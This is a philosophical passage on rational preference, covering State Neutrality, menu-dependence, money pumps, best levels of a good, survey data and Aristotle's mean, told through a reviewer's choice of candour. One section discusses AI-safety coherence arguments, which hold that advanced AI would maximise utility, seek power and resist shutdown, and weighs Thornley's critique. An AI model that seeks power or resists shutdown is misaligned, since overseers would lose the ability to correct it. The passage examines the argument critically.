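The reviewer's preference between blunt and mild depends on whether there is an audience, which is a fact about the world. This may seem to conflict with the version of expected utility theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In Savage's theory, a person is uncertain which *state* the world is in, and her acts lead to different outcomes in different states. One of his axioms, State Neutrality, requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every state.

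The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on hot days, so the outcome "I drink lemonade" violates State Neutrality unless it is rewritten as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". The reviewer can likewise replace "I make a blunt remark" with "I make a blunt remark in front of an audience". Her preferences satisfy State Neutrality once the outcomes include the setting.

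This solution creates a problem in Savage's theory, which requires a person to rank every possible act, meaning every assignment of outcomes to states. One such act would produce a blunt remark in front of an audience in the state where there is no audience. It is hard to see why a rational person should have preferences about such an act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rival theory avoids the problem because it only requires people to rank propositions they consider possible. The problem therefore comes from how Savage set up his theory, and is no reason to think that wanting different levels in different settings is irrational.

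Choices that depend on the other available options pose a more serious problem. Erna, the polite guest from Sen's example, takes the apple if there is also an orange but declines it if it is the last piece of fruit. Her first choice requires the apple to have a higher utility than nothing, and her second requires the reverse, so no utility function for "apple", "orange" and "nothing" fits both. She violates property α, the condition that a person who would choose an option from a menu would still choose it if some of the other options were removed.

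Gray tells a similar story about a party where the host puts out two mangos and two apples. Gray asks his wife for a mango, but an economist takes the other one first, and Gray quickly asks for an apple instead. Neither Gray nor Erna seems irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences lists several reasons Sen gave for violating property α. People may care about an option's position on the menu, learn something from what else is on it, or value having been free to reject an option.

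Sen adds that people may care about how a choice comes about and who makes it. Erna might happily eat the last apple if her host put it on her plate. Sen concludes that a suitably formulated theory of maximising can account for these concerns, but only if economists substantially change the regularities they usually expect of rational choices.

The contextual reading does not require preferences to depend on the menu. A reviewer can want more candour in private and less in public and still rank complete outcomes the same way whatever the menu. If she would also say less in the meeting because she could send a written critique afterwards, her preferences do depend on the menu, and she has Erna's problem.

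### Redescribing the outcomes

The usual solution to Erna's problem is to describe her options more fully. She can take an apple and leave some fruit for others when the basket also contains an orange, but otherwise the apple is the last piece. If she ranks "apple, with fruit left over" above "nothing", and "nothing" above "the last piece of fruit", both of her choices maximise a single utility function.

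Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why her preferences should then be transitive. The philosopher John Broome argues that they should be. In his view, if the other car in a comparison changes something about an option that matters to the buyer, the option's description should include that change; otherwise, the other car shouldn't affect her ranking.

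Broome's method also applies to a problem for Independence that the economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953. Most people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble in which 33 of 100 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If the prize on those 66 tickets is changed to nothing in both options, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the second. This pattern violates Independence, because the change was the same in both options. But getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may involve special regret. If we count "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome, the two preferences no longer conflict with the axiom.

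However, this can be done for any preferences. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She clearly seems to violate transitivity. But she could say that having A after turning down B is a different outcome from having A after turning down C. There are then six outcomes instead of three, and each preference concerns a different pair, so her preferences no longer form a cycle. If such descriptions are always legitimate, transitivity rules out no preferences, and premise 1 is only trivially true.

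Broome responds by limiting redescription, arguing that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners give Erna a reason to distinguish taking the last apple from taking an apple when other fruit is left, but the collector seems to have no comparable reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions an empirical limit, which is that we should describe a person's options in the way that best combines simplicity with fit to her attitudes as a whole. Other theorists accept that the axioms exclude nothing, and use them only to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires.

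On Broome's view, the axioms don't determine which distinctions are reasonable, so somebody has to decide. It is plausible to distinguish two equally blunt remarks because one is made in front of an audience, but not merely because they are made on different days of the week. A defender of the maximising reading could insist that even an audience is no reason to want less candour, but that is a claim about candour and would need its own defence.

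Hedges and colleagues give the example of a person who can earn various sums of money, some of them illicitly. If she ranks only the sums, she takes the largest. Economists usually account for her scruples by making them part of the outcome. Hedges and colleagues instead let her goal depend on the whole map from actions to outcomes, so that she can reject the largest sum because of what she would have to do to get it. Utility maximisation is then one special case among many possible goals.

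### Money pumps

The best-known argument for transitivity does not rely on the meaning of "prefer". It is the *money pump*, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, the stamp collector walks into a shop with stamp A, and she will pay 10 cents for any exchange she prefers:

1. She prefers C to A, so she pays 10 cents to exchange A for C.
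2. She prefers B to C, so she pays 10 cents to exchange C for B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays 10 cents to exchange B for A.

She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the exchanges. Proponents of this argument conclude that something must be wrong with her preferences, because each exchange followed from them.

The argument works only if stamps can be combined with money and the collector is willing to pay something for every preferred exchange, whatever has happened before. A collector who noticed after the first round what the dealer was doing might refuse to continue. She would then lose only 30 cents, even though her preferences among the stamps were still cyclic.

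The restrained reviewer would pay to make a mild remark blunt in private and a blunt remark mild in public. If she were indifferent to the setting, a dealer could keep taking her money by moving her between the two settings for free and charging her for each change of candour. But she prefers a private remark to a public one, so she will not go from private and blunt to public and blunt unless the dealer compensates her. A round trip then leaves him with no guaranteed profit. Her consistent ranking of complete outcomes protects her, and that ranking does not need to favour candour in every setting.

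### What coherence arguments prove

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps in a larger argument. They hold that any agent whose choices do not maximise expected utility will sometimes pursue a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. They call the mathematical results behind this claim "coherence theorems". They then argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems would avoid dominated strategies and would therefore maximise expected utility. They often add that such systems would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

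In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. He reviews the results usually cited for one. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms with utility functions, but don't mention dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they concern the agents' degrees of belief and place no limits on their preferences. The Complete Class Theorem mentions dominated strategies, but assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

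Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may still have no preference after the dollar is added, in which case it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function can represent it as maximising expected utility.

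The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such agents too. The agent can take the egg with the dollar, or give that up and choose between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar, so it may give up the egg with the dollar. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then take the egg alone. This leaves it worse off than if it had taken the egg with the dollar at the start.

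Thornley replies that the agent's preferences never force it to do this. It can adopt a policy of never taking an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once it has given up the egg with the dollar, it would take the album. He argues that the policy protects the agent from every money pump against incomplete preferences. The policy also never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they fail if completeness does.

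One commenter answered with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any possible world to any other, and nobody can pump money out of it. If it would pay to switch from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand payment to switch from world 3 back to world 1. Otherwise it would lose money by making all three switches. Thornley accepts the theorem, but points out that it only excludes cycles and does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. The commenter had also noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

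By the end of the exchange the two agreed on most of the mathematics. The commenter granted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but found his definition odd because people who describe a theorem in ordinary English never list all its assumptions. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* preferred the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's looser definition, which covers any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. Many results meet that definition. A third reader thought that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness. Thornley's policy shows that incomplete preferences need not lead to losses, but not that advanced agents will have them.

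The first commenter said that coherence theorems alone cannot show that AI is dangerous. One also has to argue that AI systems will have goals, and the commenter thought there were plausible arguments for this that don't rely on coherence theorems.

Whether Thornley or the critics are right makes little difference to the question of what valuing involves. Even if the critics could prove that every agent without a utility function will sometimes lose out by its own standards, the proof would not apply to the restrained reviewer, because she has a utility function, the one with the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1. She would pass every test of coherence that her blunter colleagues pass and still prefer less candour in the meeting.

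## Why there can be a best amount of a good thing

The restrained reviewer's ranking is consistent, but that does not explain why anyone who values candour would rank things that way. If candour is good, it seems that more of it should always be better.

Economists often assume that people always want more of the things they buy. Rockafellar (2022), in *Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations*, lists a common axiom that a person always prefers a bundle with more of some good and no less of any other. He adds that economists often need only a weaker version, in which extra goods never lower a person's utility and her utility never reaches a maximum. Under this version, she may have had enough bread, but there is always something she would like more of.

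Even the claim that extra bread is never worse holds only if you can get rid of the extra. Somebody with fifty loaves can eat two and give away the rest. The reviewer can't give away surplus candour. Once she has told the meeting that the paper is worthless, she can't take half of it back. The excess can't be given away when a body temperature is too high or a speech is too long, either.

Tversky (1992) makes a similar distinction in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of the psychologist. It is natural to assume that everyone prefers more money to less and less pain to more. But people normally prefer an intermediate level of temperature, risk or conservatism, and the preferred level varies from person to person.

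A person can have a best level of something she values for at least four reasons:

- *Trade-offs*: more of it leaves her with less of something else she values.
- *Satiation*: beyond some level, more of it adds nothing.
- *A cap*: it can add only so much to the value of the whole outcome, however much of it there is.
- *A set-point*: she has a target level, and departures from it in either direction count as worse.

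### Trade-offs

Some trade-offs come from scarcity. Suppose the reviewer has ten minutes to explain the flaw and how to fix it. Every minute on either topic is worth something to her, but less than the previous minute on that topic. If *t* minutes on a topic are worth √*t*, then five minutes on each are worth 2 × √5 ≈ 4.5, while ten minutes on the flaw are worth √10 ≈ 3.2. The best amount of time to spend on the flaw is five minutes, because a sixth would still be useful, but less useful than the minute of advice it would replace.

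Other trade-offs arise because more of one thing directly means less of another. Gordon College's essay *Values* gives the example of driving. Researchers who studied how precisely drivers judge the arrival of another vehicle were surprised to find that drivers acted "too soon". Drivers also care about safety, and stopping early is nearly always safer, so acting early looks like a mistake only if accuracy is all that matters. Driving closer to other vehicles is more accurate, but less safe and less tolerant of others. Safety matters most in some situations, and speed or kindness in others. Older drivers, whose reflexes are slower, may leave larger gaps.

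The essay describes good driving as maximising all these values, not just one or a few. This can't mean getting the most of each, because the values are in tension. Maximising them all is closer to what the opening section called *choose the best*, and a driver who does it will usually be less accurate than she could have been.

### How good and bad effects add up to a peak

Coombs wanted to explain why so many preferences have a single peak. He thought that any difficult choice involves a conflict between benefits and drawbacks, and proposed two principles, which Tversky quotes: "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate". In 1977, he and the mathematician George Avrunin showed how these principles produce a peak.

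In the simplest case, a person chooses how much of one thing to have, and the argument has three steps:

1. Each extra unit brings less additional benefit than the one before.
2. Each extra unit brings more additional harm than the one before.
3. The net gain from an extra unit therefore keeps shrinking, and once it becomes a loss, it can never become a gain again.

The total can rise at first, but once it starts to fall, it can't rise again. The best level may also be at one end of the scale. If the harm of the first unit already exceeds its benefit, the best level is zero, and if the harm of each added unit stays below its benefit, the best level is the maximum. "Satiate" here means only that the benefit grows more and more slowly, not that it ever stops growing.

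Both principles matter. Suppose that each degree of candour brings the same benefit, so that the total benefit is 2*x*, but each further degree adds less harm than the last, because the colleague has already been shamed. If the total harm is 5√*x*, silence is worth 0, a remark at level 1 is worth 2 − 5 = −3, and a remark at level 10, the bluntest, is worth about 20 − 15.8 = 4.2. The bluntest remark is then best, although a slightly candid one is worse than silence. If the harm is 7√*x* instead, silence is best. Anyone who predicts a moderate best level has to show that the harm does not level off in this way.

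The result also depends on how many components vary at once. According to *Publications of George Avrunin*, a single peak is inevitable with one component, quite likely with two, and "must be contrived" with three or more. A reviewer who chooses only her level of candour varies one component. If she also chooses how long to speak and whom to address, she varies three, and Coombs and Avrunin's principles no longer guarantee that her preferences will have a single peak.

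### The reviewer's best level

Suppose that a remark with candour *x* has a benefit of 12√*x*, because people learn about the flaw, and does harm of *kx*², because it humiliates her colleague. The number *k* depends on the setting. The value of the remark is then

12√*x* − *kx*².

At the best level, a tiny increase in candour adds as much benefit as harm. The benefit grows at a rate of 6/√*x* and the harm at a rate of 2*kx*. Setting these equal gives *x*^(3/2) = 3/*k*.

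In the public meeting, let *k* be 3/8. Then *x*^(3/2) = 8, so the best level is 4. In the office, where nobody else is listening, let *k* be 1/9. Then *x*^(3/2) = 27, so the best level is 9.

| Candour | Benefit | Harm in public | Value in public | Harm in private | Value in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 0.1 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 1.8 | 22.2 |
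| 9 | 36 | 30.4 | 5.6 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 0.4 | 11.1 | 26.8 |

In the meeting, raising candour from level 3 to level 4 is worth doing because it adds about 3.2 to the benefit and 2.6 to the harm. Going from 4 to 5 is not worth it, since that adds only 2.8 to the benefit and 3.4 to the harm. If "low" candour means 4 and "high" means 9, benefit minus harm also gives the same ranking as her conditional preference network: private-high (27), private-low (22.2), public-low (18) and public-high (5.6).

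A defender of the maximising reading can accept all these numbers. The benefit of candour rises all the way to 10 and is the same in both settings. The harm also rises all the way, and only the difference between them peaks. The reviewer was less candid in the meeting than in the office because candour did more harm there, just as she might buy less coffee when its price rises even though she still wants more.

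This reply is correct if the numbers describe how the reviewer really values candour. But we can infer at most the totals from her choices, and different benefits and harms can produce the same totals. Suppose the benefit of candour in public is 12√*x* − *x*²/8 and the harm to her colleague is only *x*²/4. The total is the same as before at every level of candour, but the benefit itself now peaks at about 8.3, because she thinks candour becomes crude beyond that point. We can't tell from her ranking of remarks in the meeting which description is right.

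The two descriptions do differ when nothing could hurt her colleague. On the original numbers, she would go to 10, as she would whenever *k* was below about 0.095. On the alternative numbers, she would stop at about 8.3.

### Satiation and caps

Satiation alone produces a plateau rather than a peak. Suppose that at level 7 the reviewer has explained the flaw, its consequences and her verdict, and that blunter wording would convey nothing more. If she values candour only for what it conveys, levels 7 to 10 are equally good. Even a slight harm that increases with candour then makes 7 the single best level.

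A best level of this kind can stay the same even when the harm varies. If the benefit rises by 3 for each degree of candour up to 7 and then stops rising, and the harm is again *kx*², the best level is exactly 7 for every positive *k* up to 3/14. A reviewer who chose 7 in many different settings would seem to have a target level of candour, although she would not object to more if it did no harm.

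A cap limits how much a value can add to the overall goodness of an outcome. Someone's pleasure may keep increasing after the increases stop making the outcome better. The philosopher Larry Temkin developed a model in which every ideal, such as utility or equality, has an upper limit of this kind. He compares it to gymnastics scoring.

Such limits are appealing partly because, in some cases, many small things don't seem to add up to a large one. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) asks audiences to compare two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the person later forgets. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that well over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the second life, however long the lives are. A limit on how bad mosquito bites can make a life would explain this preference.

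Caps would also avoid the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a billion people with wonderful lives. If utility can add only a limited amount to how good an outcome is, adding more people eventually stops making the outcome better. Temkin does not insist on this solution. He compares himself to a juggler with several precious balls who knows he must drop one but can't decide which.

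A cap on what a value can contribute is consistent with the maximising reading only if the contribution can never reach the cap. Suppose *x* units of a value contribute 100*x*/(*x* + 10) points. Ten units contribute 50 points, 90 units contribute 90, and 990 units contribute 99. No amount contributes 100, but more is always better, as the maximising reading requires. If each unit instead contributes one point up to 100 units, and further units add nothing, the maximising reading is false above 100 units.

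The philosopher Michael Huemer argues on his blog Fake Nous that both kinds of cap have unacceptable results. Suppose that utility can contribute at most 100 points and equality at most 10. In world E, everyone in a vast population has the same low level of welfare. World U has just as many people, but only the worst-off live at that level and everyone else is better off. Both worlds are close to the cap on utility, so E might get 99 points for utility and 10 for equality, while U gets 99.9 and 2. E then ranks above U, although nobody in U is worse off than anyone in E.

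One could give different levels of welfare separate caps, but Huemer shows that this leads to a similar problem. Suppose that low-welfare lives can contribute up to 50 points and high-welfare lives up to 100. U has a great many lives of each kind, so it could get nearly 150 points for utility. If everyone in U rose to the level of its best-off people, there would be only high-welfare lives and the total would be about 100, so this view implies that raising people's welfare would make the world worse.

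Huemer also objects that, on any capped model, the value a new child would add depends on how many people have already lived and how well off they were, so people deciding whether to have a child would have a reason to study ancient Egypt.

These objections are strong against caps on the welfare of whole populations, because each person's life seems to matter regardless of how many others there have been. They are much weaker against a cap on candour. If three reviewers have already exposed the flaw, a fourth candid remark quite plausibly adds little, so the fourth reviewer has a reason to find out what the others said before her.

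Huemer also offers a reason to distrust the feeling that value levels off. People often judge an outcome by how strongly they feel about it, and feelings can only get so strong. A billion lives don't produce a thousand times the emotion that a million lives do, but they may still matter a thousand times as much. Likewise, a reviewer may feel nothing extra about candour above level 7 because her feelings have reached their limit, even though more candour would still be better.

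### Set-points

When a quantity has a set-point, having too much of it is worse than having the set-point amount, even if the excess doesn't reduce anything else of value. Body temperature is the standard example. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) built a mathematical model of how animals learn to keep such quantities near their set-points. In the model, an animal's *drive* is the distance between its present state and its set-point. The *reward* of an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive, so an event that increases the drive has a negative reward.

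Suppose an animal's target temperature is 37°C and its drive is the square of its distance from that target, which is one version the model allows. At 35°C, the drive is 2² = 4. Warming the animal by one degree reduces the drive to 1, so the reward is 3. The next degree brings it to 37°C, for a reward of 1. A third degree takes it past the target, for a reward of −1, and a fourth has a reward of −3. The rewards for these one-degree increases differ only because each starts from a different temperature.

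In versions like this one, an outcome is more rewarding the further the animal is below its target. This fits experiments that Keramati and Gutkin cite, in which hungrier rats worked harder for food. In other experiments, researchers gave thirsty animals water partly by mouth and partly through a tube into the stomach. The total amount of water determined when the animals stopped seeking more, regardless of how much of it they had tasted.

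The water experiments are weaker evidence for a set-point than they seem, because an animal would also stop drinking if more water simply had no further benefit. To show that too much is worse, we need cases where an animal avoids or corrects an excess, and there are many involving temperature. *The Mind in the Wheel*, from the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, points out that putting on a heavy down coat is a good idea in Saskatchewan in January and a bad one in Arizona in summer.

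The blog then describes a mouse in a cage with a red lever that raises the temperature and a blue lever that lowers it. If the mouse gave each lever a single value, it would learn on a hot day that the red lever was bad, and it would still avoid that lever when the cage became too cold. Slime Mold Time Mold concludes that minds do not represent value at all, and only track how actions affect various errors. But the example only rules out one fixed value for warming. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, animals calculate rewards from their present state, so warming can have a positive value when they are cold and a negative one when they are hot.

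Coombs had used the idea of a target in psychology long before he derived peaks from good and bad effects. In his *ideal-point model*, a person prefers option A to option B exactly when A is closer to her ideal. If political candidates differ only in how far left or right they are, no voter can prefer both a left-wing and a right-wing candidate to one in the centre.

Eleven levels of candour can be ranked without ties in 39,916,800 ways, but only 1,024 of those rankings have a single peak. In a single-peaked ranking, the worst level must be at one end of the scale, 0 or 10. Once it is removed, the next worst must be at one end of what remains, and so on. There are two possibilities at each of ten steps, which gives 2¹⁰ rankings. Only one of these, which ranks the levels in order from 10 as best to 0 as worst, fits the maximising reading. The claim that the reviewer has a single peak is therefore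 much less specific than the claim that she always wants more, but it would still be false if she preferred both 2 and 8 to 5.

### Is minimising distance just maximising?

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its total reward also minimises its total distance from the set-point over time, if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. This may suggest that aiming for a set-point is a form of maximising.

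The condition about time is essential. Suppose an animal starts at a distance of 4 from its target, and that the drive equals the distance. It could go straight to the target and stay there, which yields rewards of 4, 0 and 0. Or it could drift to a distance of 10, remain there for a while and then go to the target, which yields rewards of −6, 0 and 10. Both routes total 4, even though the second might kill the animal, because the reward lost by moving away is regained on the way back. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the direct route is still worth 4, but the detour is worth −6 + 0 + 2.5 = −3.5.

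With that condition in place, the animal maximises reward but not its temperature, which has a set-point. The proof is therefore about choosing the best option, and doesn't support the maximising reading's claim that more is better.

Someone who thinks valuing means maximising might reply that the animal really values closeness to its target, and that more closeness is always better. This reply failed for the reviewer, because candour is not the same as suitable candour. It works better for health, which arguably means something like closeness to the right levels of temperature, blood sugar and so on. So someone can always want more health without always wanting higher levels of any of these.

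Research on family size shows that how well a best amount describes people's preferences can depend on which quantity is considered. Tversky reports that Coombs and his wife Lolagene studied in many countries how many children people wanted and of which sex. An ideal total number of children and an ideal balance between boys and girls fitted people's preferences better than an ideal number of boys and an ideal number of girls. For example, parents who want two children, one of each sex, want a son if they have a daughter but not if they already have a son, although their ideal balance is the same in both cases.

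Even if a set-point evolved because of a trade-off, the animal need not be making that trade-off itself. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution may have set the targets, presumably because both overheating and freezing are harmful. But an overheated animal wants to be cooler, rather than wanting more warmth and reluctantly giving it up to survive.

### Taking the costs away

Suppose that the reviewer could speak without any cost. Nothing she said would hurt her colleague, use up time or affect anything else she cared about. What she would choose depends on why she has a best level:

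| Reason for the best level | Choice when candour is free | Does she always prefer more, other things equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | 10 | Yes |
| Satiation | Any level from the satiation point up | No, she becomes indifferent |
| Cap | 10, or any level from the cap up if candour reaches it | Only if candour never reaches the cap |
| Set-point | The target | No, above the target she prefers less |

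More than one reason can apply to the same person. The reviewer might have a target of 8 but stop at 4 in the meeting for her colleague's sake. Without that concern, she would go up to 8, but not to 10.

### What people choose in a perfect world

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked thousands of people a similar question. They tested what they call the *maximisation principle*, that people would want the highest possible level of anything good if nothing practical stood in the way. The alternative is that people would want only a limited level even in an ideal world, an idea the researchers find in Aristotle and in several East Asian traditions. They stress the difference between how important people think something is and how much of it they want.

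The first study had 2,392 participants from Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. They chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. They also wrote down their ideal IQ and how long they would like to live, first if they aged normally and then if a magic pill kept them young.

The second study repeated this in 27 nations. The abstract gives its sample as 6,239, but the accepted manuscript gives a final sample of 5,650, which is also the sum of the national samples. The researchers recruited 6,874 people, then excluded 442 who did not live in the right country and 782 who failed an attention check. Including the inattentive participants did not change the conclusions.

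In both studies, people's ideals for themselves averaged around 70% to 80% of the maximum. In the first study, fewer than one in ten chose the maximum for happiness, compared with more than a third for health. The average ideal IQ was about 123. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with the pill. Even with the pill, only 29.3% wanted to live forever.

The researchers had predicted lower ideals in what they call holistic cultures, those influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They argue that people there are more likely to see good and bad experiences as dependent on each other, to expect change and to think of themselves in context. The average ideal was 74.4 in holistic cultures and 80.0 elsewhere in the first study, and 71.8 and 78.2 in the second, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Culture explained only 3% to 4%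 of the variation in answers that demographics did not, so people within each group differed far more than the groups did. With the pill, the median ideal lifespan was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere.

People in some countries tend to avoid the ends of any scale, which could produce the same difference without any difference in ideals. Hornsey and colleagues give three replies:

- The difference also appeared for IQ and lifespan, where people wrote their own numbers.
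- Indonesia and the Philippines are Asian and collectivist but not holistic, and they had the fourth- and third-highest ideals of the 27 nations.
- There was no reliable overall difference in people's ideals for society, although those questions used the same kind of scale.

The reply about IQ is weak, because the difference in the second study was only about three points and could have been chance. The comparison with Indonesia and the Philippines is more persuasive. However, all three replies concern only the difference between cultures. People everywhere might still avoid the top of a scale, which would make their ideals look more moderate than they are. The lifespan answers are the best evidence against that, since most people did not choose "forever" although it was an option.

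It is harder to tell whether people were imagining unstated drawbacks. The questions removed obstacles to getting good things, but not the consequences of having them. On the happiness scale, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so someone who chose it would have to be happy even at her mother's funeral. The top of the self-esteem scale was "100% unshakeable self-esteem", which sounds like being unable to learn from criticism. A person could want to live only to 120 because her friends would not have the life-extending pill.

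The answers about health fit this explanation. The top of that scale was "completely healthy", and it is hard to think of anything a person would lose by being so. Health is also close to being a set-point described as a value, since nobody can overshoot it. If people stop short of the maximum mainly because of its downsides, more of them should choose the maximum for health than for happiness, and more did. But many people also stopped short of complete health, which hidden downsides do not easily explain. They may have thought it unrealistic or greedy to ask for perfection, even in imagination.

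The survey is therefore good evidence that people who want happiness and freedom often don't want the maximum, but much weaker evidence that they would reject the maximum if everything else were equal. It also doesn't distinguish satiation, where more would be no better, from a set-point, where more would be worse. Someone who picks 75 for happiness could hold either view of 95. To find out which, the researchers would have had to ask her to choose between 75 and 95, and assure her that she could still grieve at 95.

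## Aristotle's mean, and values that cannot be had in excess

In the fourth century BC, the Greek philosopher Aristotle defined virtue partly by the idea that a good thing can have a best amount. Book 2 of his *Nicomachean Ethics* describes a virtue of character, such as courage or generosity, as a settled state that aims at a mean between too much and too little. But in the same chapter Aristotle denies that anyone can have too much courage. The two claims look inconsistent, and how they fit together affects what people commit themselves to when they say they value honesty.

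Aristotle's mean is the right amount of something, and a person's preference can peak at the wrong amount. His virtuous person, however, also wants the right amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that Aristotle distinguishes her from someone who is merely *continent*, who does the right thing while an emotion or appetite pulls her the other way. If 4 is the right level of candour in the meeting, a continent reviewer stops at 4 but still badly wants to say the rest, whereas a virtuous reviewer is content with 4. The maximising reading fits the continent reviewer better because she still wants more, but it would be strange if only she valued candour.

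### The trainer and the wrestler

Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of mean. The mean *of the thing itself* is the midpoint between two extremes and is the same for everyone. If ten is many and two is few, the mean is six. The mean *relative to us* is whatever is neither too much nor too little, and it varies from person to person. If ten measures of food are too much for somebody and two are too little, the trainer won't necessarily order six, which may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner.

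Hursthouse (2008), in *The Central Doctrine of the Mean*, adds detail to the example. The trainer might give a beginner four measures and Milo eight, then reduce Milo's to four once he has put on weight. The trainer would also allow for illness, the season and the kind of food.

Hursthouse argues that the aim that fixes the right amount "relative to us" is the human good, not whatever each person is trying to achieve. If any aim would do, vicious people could hit the mean as easily as virtuous ones. A woman who wants her husband away so that she can see her lover, for example, may judge perfectly how keen to sound about his trip. The contextual reading does not restrict aims in this way. On that reading, a reviewer who carefully adjusts her candour to ruin a rival also has a best level of candour in each setting, but Aristotle would not call it the mean.

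The mean need not be a single point, either. Losin (1987), in *Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean*, bases this on Aristotle's comparison of the virtuous person to an archer, who can hit the same bullseye with many different shots. In the meeting, levels 3 to 5 might all be right.

### More than the amount, and not always moderate

The amount is only one of the things a person has to get right. For Aristotle, anger, fear, pity and other feelings also need the right occasion, object, person, purpose and manner. For a candid reviewer, that could mean the following:

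- *Occasion*: she raises the flaw while her colleague can still correct it.
- *Object*: she criticises his method, not his accent.
- *Person*: she tells him, and anyone else who has to rely on the paper.
- *Purpose*: she wants to improve the paper, not to show off.
- *Manner*: she speaks plainly and doesn't sneer.

Aristotle's doctrine of the mean doesn't advise moderation, although the philosopher Bernard Williams called it "a substantively depressing doctrine in favor of moderation". *Aristotle's Ethics* points out that the right amount of anger is whatever is proportionate to the situation, which may be a lot, as long as the anger doesn't overwhelm reason.

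Young (1996), in *The Doctrine of the Mean*, suggests that what lies between two extremes is a person's whole pattern of reactions, rather than each reaction. He compares a meek person, an irascible one and a "gentle" one, who has the virtue concerned with anger. With made-up numbers from 0 to 10, their anger might look like this:

| Provocation | Meek | Gentle | Irascible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 5 |
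| Moderate | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Extreme | 4 | 9 | 9 |

The gentle person gets as angry as the irascible person when the provocation is extreme, and stays as calm as the meek person when it is small. Someone whose anger was always a moderate 5 would be wrong in two of the three rows.

### Urmson and Hursthouse on quantity

In *Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean*, Urmson (1980, first published in 1973) defends the doctrine as a largely true claim about amounts. According to Martin (1994), in *An Ingenuous Account of the Doctrine of the Mean*, Urmson holds that each virtue has its own feeling, which people can be disposed to show to the right extent, or to the wrong extent in either of two opposed ways.

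Hursthouse replied in *A False Doctrine of the Mean* (1981) that feeling and acting rightly is not a matter of quantity. She imagines a "fearless phobic", who is terrified of mice, the dark and enclosed spaces but not of death, pain or injury. He may fear as many things as a brave person does, but he isn't brave, because he fears the wrong things. Motives are even harder to treat as amounts, since a person can have neither too many reasons nor too few and still act for the wrong ones.

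Another of her examples is less damaging to Urmson. She thinks the typical bad-tempered person overreacts to trivial annoyances and underreacts to serious wrongs. If he felt 9, 5 and 1 in the three rows of the table, his total anger would equal the gentle person's. But he is too angry in the top row and not angry enough in the bottom one, so his fault is still in how much anger he feels relative to the provocation.

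In 2008, Hursthouse called Aristotle's doctrine of the mean "simply whacky", a leftover from ancient science. Aristotle had used the same principle to argue that the heart has three chambers, with blood of intermediate quantity and heat in the middle one. She keeps only the image of the target, whose centre an archer can miss in any direction.

One could try to defend the doctrine of the mean by counting each wrong response as one too many and each missing response as one too few. Someone with phobias might then fear three harmless things too many and three dangerous things too few. Sir Lancelot loved only one woman, but she was the king's wife, so he fell in love once too often. Martin considers this defence and rejects it, partly because it turns "the mean" into another name for "what is right". Learning that bad people act when good people wouldn't doesn't help anyone become good.

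Martin himself proposes that every virtue has at least one vice of excess and one of deficiency, and possibly many others. If a virtue involves feeling something to the right degree, a person who gets everything else right can still feel it too much or too little. This argument works unless the right amount is at one end of the scale. Young notes that, for all Aristotle knew, alcohol is always harmful. If so, the right amount is none, and nobody can drink too little.

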